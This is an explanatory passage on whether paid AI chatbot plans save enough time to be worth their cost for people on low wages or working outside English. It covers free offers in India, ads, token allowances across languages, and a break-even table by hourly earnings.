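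Google's offer was more generous because it gave students in India free access to a plan in the $20 price range. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI announces one year ChatGPT Go subscription for free in India* valued that plan, Google AI Pro, at 19,500 rupees. The telecom company Airtel also gave customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, a subscription to an AI search service. While such an offer lasts, the plan costs the student nothing, and the main financial risk is forgetting to cancel if it renews automatically.

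In August 2026, OpenAI extended ads on ChatGPT's free and Go plans to India. Gupta reports that the ads are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's answers, so users can scroll past them. If ads took up ten minutes of a user's month, avoiding them would be worth about $4 at the median US wage and 19 cents at Argentina's minimum wage. Avoiding ads is therefore a weak reason for someone on a low wage to buy Plus.

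### Languages other than English

Chatbots can help people who don't work in English. AI raised scores by a large amount in the Argentine experiment, which was in Spanish, and workers in Korea and Denmark reported time savings close to those in the United States. But none of these studies tested the same task in two languages, so they don't show whether the answers were as good as they would have been in English.

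Results in Spanish may not apply to languages with much less written text for models to learn from. NDTV reported that OpenAI promised better support for Indian languages when it launched Go in India. That suggests there was room for improvement, but it doesn't show how good the answers in those languages are now.

A usage allowance can also run out sooner in some languages than in others, because the same sentence can take more tokens. If a request and its answer take twice as many tokens in Bengali as in English, the allowance covers half as many requests. On ChatGPT Plus, this affects agents and slower reasoning but not quick replies. An agent that mostly writes computer code would be affected less than one that writes long reports in Bengali.

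If the free model makes many mistakes in a user's language and the paid one makes few, paying could save that user more checking time than it would for an English speaker. If both are equally poor, the subscriber pays $20 a month and still has to do the checking. Someone who is comfortable in English can try the same request in both languages with the free version before deciding to pay.

### Break-even time by hourly earnings

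The table shows how much more time a $20 plan has to save each month than the free version, assuming no extra cost from errors. For a $5 local plan, each figure is a quarter as large. Any figure above 173 hours exceeds a full-time working month.

| Hourly earnings | All time kept | Half kept | A quarter kept | A tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40 h | 80 h | 160 h | 400 h |
| $1 | 20 h | 40 h | 80 h | 200 h |
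| $2 | 10 h | 20 h | 40 h | 100 h |
| $5 | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 40 h |
| $10 | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 20 h |
| $24.51 (median US wage) | 49 min | 1 h 38 min | 3 h 16 min | 8 h 10 min |
| $50 | 24 min | 48 min | 1 h 36 min | 4 h |
| $100 | 12 min | 24 min | 48 min | 2 h |
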